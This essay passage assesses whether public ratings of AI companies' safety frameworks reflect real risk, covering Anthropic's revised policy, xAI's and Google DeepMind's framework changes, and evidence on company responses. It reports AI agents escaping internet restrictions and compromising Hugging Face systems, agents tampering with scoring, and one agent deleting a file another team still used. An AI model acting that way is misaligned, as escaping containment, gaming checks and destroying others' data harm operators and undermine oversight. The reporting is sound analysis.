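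Stelling and colleagues assume, without testing it, that better frameworks correlate with lower risk. They calculate that a company matching the best score on each criterion would score 51%, compared with a median of 18%, and say closing this gap could make AI substantially safer if the assumption holds. They suggest later work could check whether companies with stronger commitments also have better documented practices.

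Testing the grades against incidents would be harder because SaferAI rated only twelve companies, and its first ratings date from 2024. Incidents also become public unevenly, so a company that reports its failures could look more dangerous than one that hides them.

One serious incident involved OpenAI, which has SaferAI's second-highest grade. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A single case can't show that the ranking is wrong, especially as a company that runs more AI agents has more opportunities for such an incident. But second place among twelve weak scores doesn't mean that OpenAI can reliably contain its models.

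Even without outcome data, we can see that a grade based on a framework could mislead, most simply when a company breaks its promise. xAI did this in July 2025, when it released Grok 4 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues still gave xAI 75% for its commitments to report risks publicly, the joint highest score on that criterion, and a reader who knew only that score would have expected a model card. xAI's draft framework had also set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published in August, left those thresholds out.

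A company can also keep its promise and achieve little if the process it promised is badly designed. Meta got the highest score, 75%, for planning to add newly discovered risks to its assessments. But its process starts only when a model can carry out a threat scenario from beginning to end, so a model that made most of an attack much easier might not trigger it. Likewise, Anthropic got 75% for external review, but the reviewer was to check only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether they worked.

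One objection to the ratings by Stelling and colleagues is that they underrate careful companies whose documents give little detail. Stelling and colleagues reply that companies ought to document their risk management practices publicly. That is a fair demand for accountability, but it doesn't make a low score evidence of dangerous conduct.

What a company writes also depends on who will read it. A public ranking rewards bold promises, which are easy to make for a company with no dangerous models. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest-scoring company is not one of the five that Stelling and colleagues consider the leading developers. They suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, but also that companies further from the frontier face less pressure to carry out what they write. By contrast, where a law such as California's SB 53 fines a company for violating its own framework,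 the company's lawyers have a reason to weaken its promises by replacing "will" with "may". Either pressure could therefore change a company's score without any change in how the company works.

### Telling revision from retreat

Companies should revise their frameworks as they learn, and a rater has to judge whether each revision is an improvement. Anthropic's policy of 24 February 2026 is hard to judge. The old version implied that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The new version drops that commitment and turns some future safeguards, such as security strong enough to stop theft by a state, into recommendations for the whole industry.

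Williams and Freund set out the company's reasons in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic argued that if it paused while less careful developers continued, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research, without making the world much safer. It also said that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. If this second reason is right, a stricter promise can earn a company a higher score while making its risk assessments less honest.

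Critics replied that the pause commitment had made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. If the company instead reported that risk was too high and released the model anyway, it would not face the same scrutiny. Some also felt misled because Anthropic had let people think the promise was firmer than it was. A footnote already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if competitors had weaker ones. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

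Their first reaction was negative, but they came to prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't keep. They also value what the policy added. Anthropic is to publish a risk report every three to six months, explaining its decisions to proceed and covering some models it uses only internally. It also publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals. The company kept its existing safeguards. It still writes the reports and judges its own progress, and it promises independent review only in narrow circumstances.

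Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies publish a log of changes with reasons. They credit Anthropic with explaining this change at length, but found no clear justification for several of Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind's earlier framework set a threshold for models that could speed up AI research to, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate. The later one uses only the phrase "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also lets the company justify a release by how little risk the model adds compared with competitors' models.

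Publishing the reason for a change lets outsiders dispute it, but a company that wants a change for commercial reasons can still offer a good justification. The rater can look at whether current safeguards got weaker, whether the change came just before a release that the old rule might have blocked, and whether outsiders can check the replacement. Anthropic does well on the first test and only moderately on the last. Its new policy also dropped nuclear and radiological risks without explanation. A sensible rating would lower the score for commitment, since Anthropic now promises less, and separately record whether the risk reports appear on time and contain anything unwelcome to the company.

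### One grade for very different models

A company's grade is also a poor guide to how any particular model behaves. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One test uses 25 scenarios to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, such as by tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary they should respect. In one example, an agent meant to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, while its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

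These figures measure models, not management, so they can't show whether Google DeepMind's grade is right. They do show that the grade wouldn't help a customer choose between the two models. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also lead SaferAI's ranking. This would make sense if good frameworks led to well-behaved models, but two companies are too few to establish that, and both may have put more research into this problem.

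### Whether companies respond to outside findings

Ratings could still be useful if they pushed companies to improve, but the evidence so far is not encouraging. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were assessing them, and the revisions lowered each company's score on several criteria.

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, provides broader evidence on how companies respond to tests of their models. It examines 449 evaluation reports from governments, universities and independent evaluators. The reports contained 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, such as a new safeguard that it attributed to the finding.

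Companies may have fixed some of these problems quietly, or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, so the share they ignored is probably lower. The study also concerns findings about models, which are usually more specific than a low mark for risk governance. A company that doesn't visibly respond to a concrete hazard in its own model seems unlikely to reorganise because of a low mark, unless customers or regulators attach consequences to that mark.

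The Belfer Center study recommends formal procedures for companies to respond to findings and for outsiders to verify the fixes, as in food and drug regulation. Software assessments did part of this by having senior managers agree in advance to act on the recommendations. But Curtis admitted that many organisations made no lasting gains after an assessment, often because executives did not fund the improvements or nobody wrote a plan for them.
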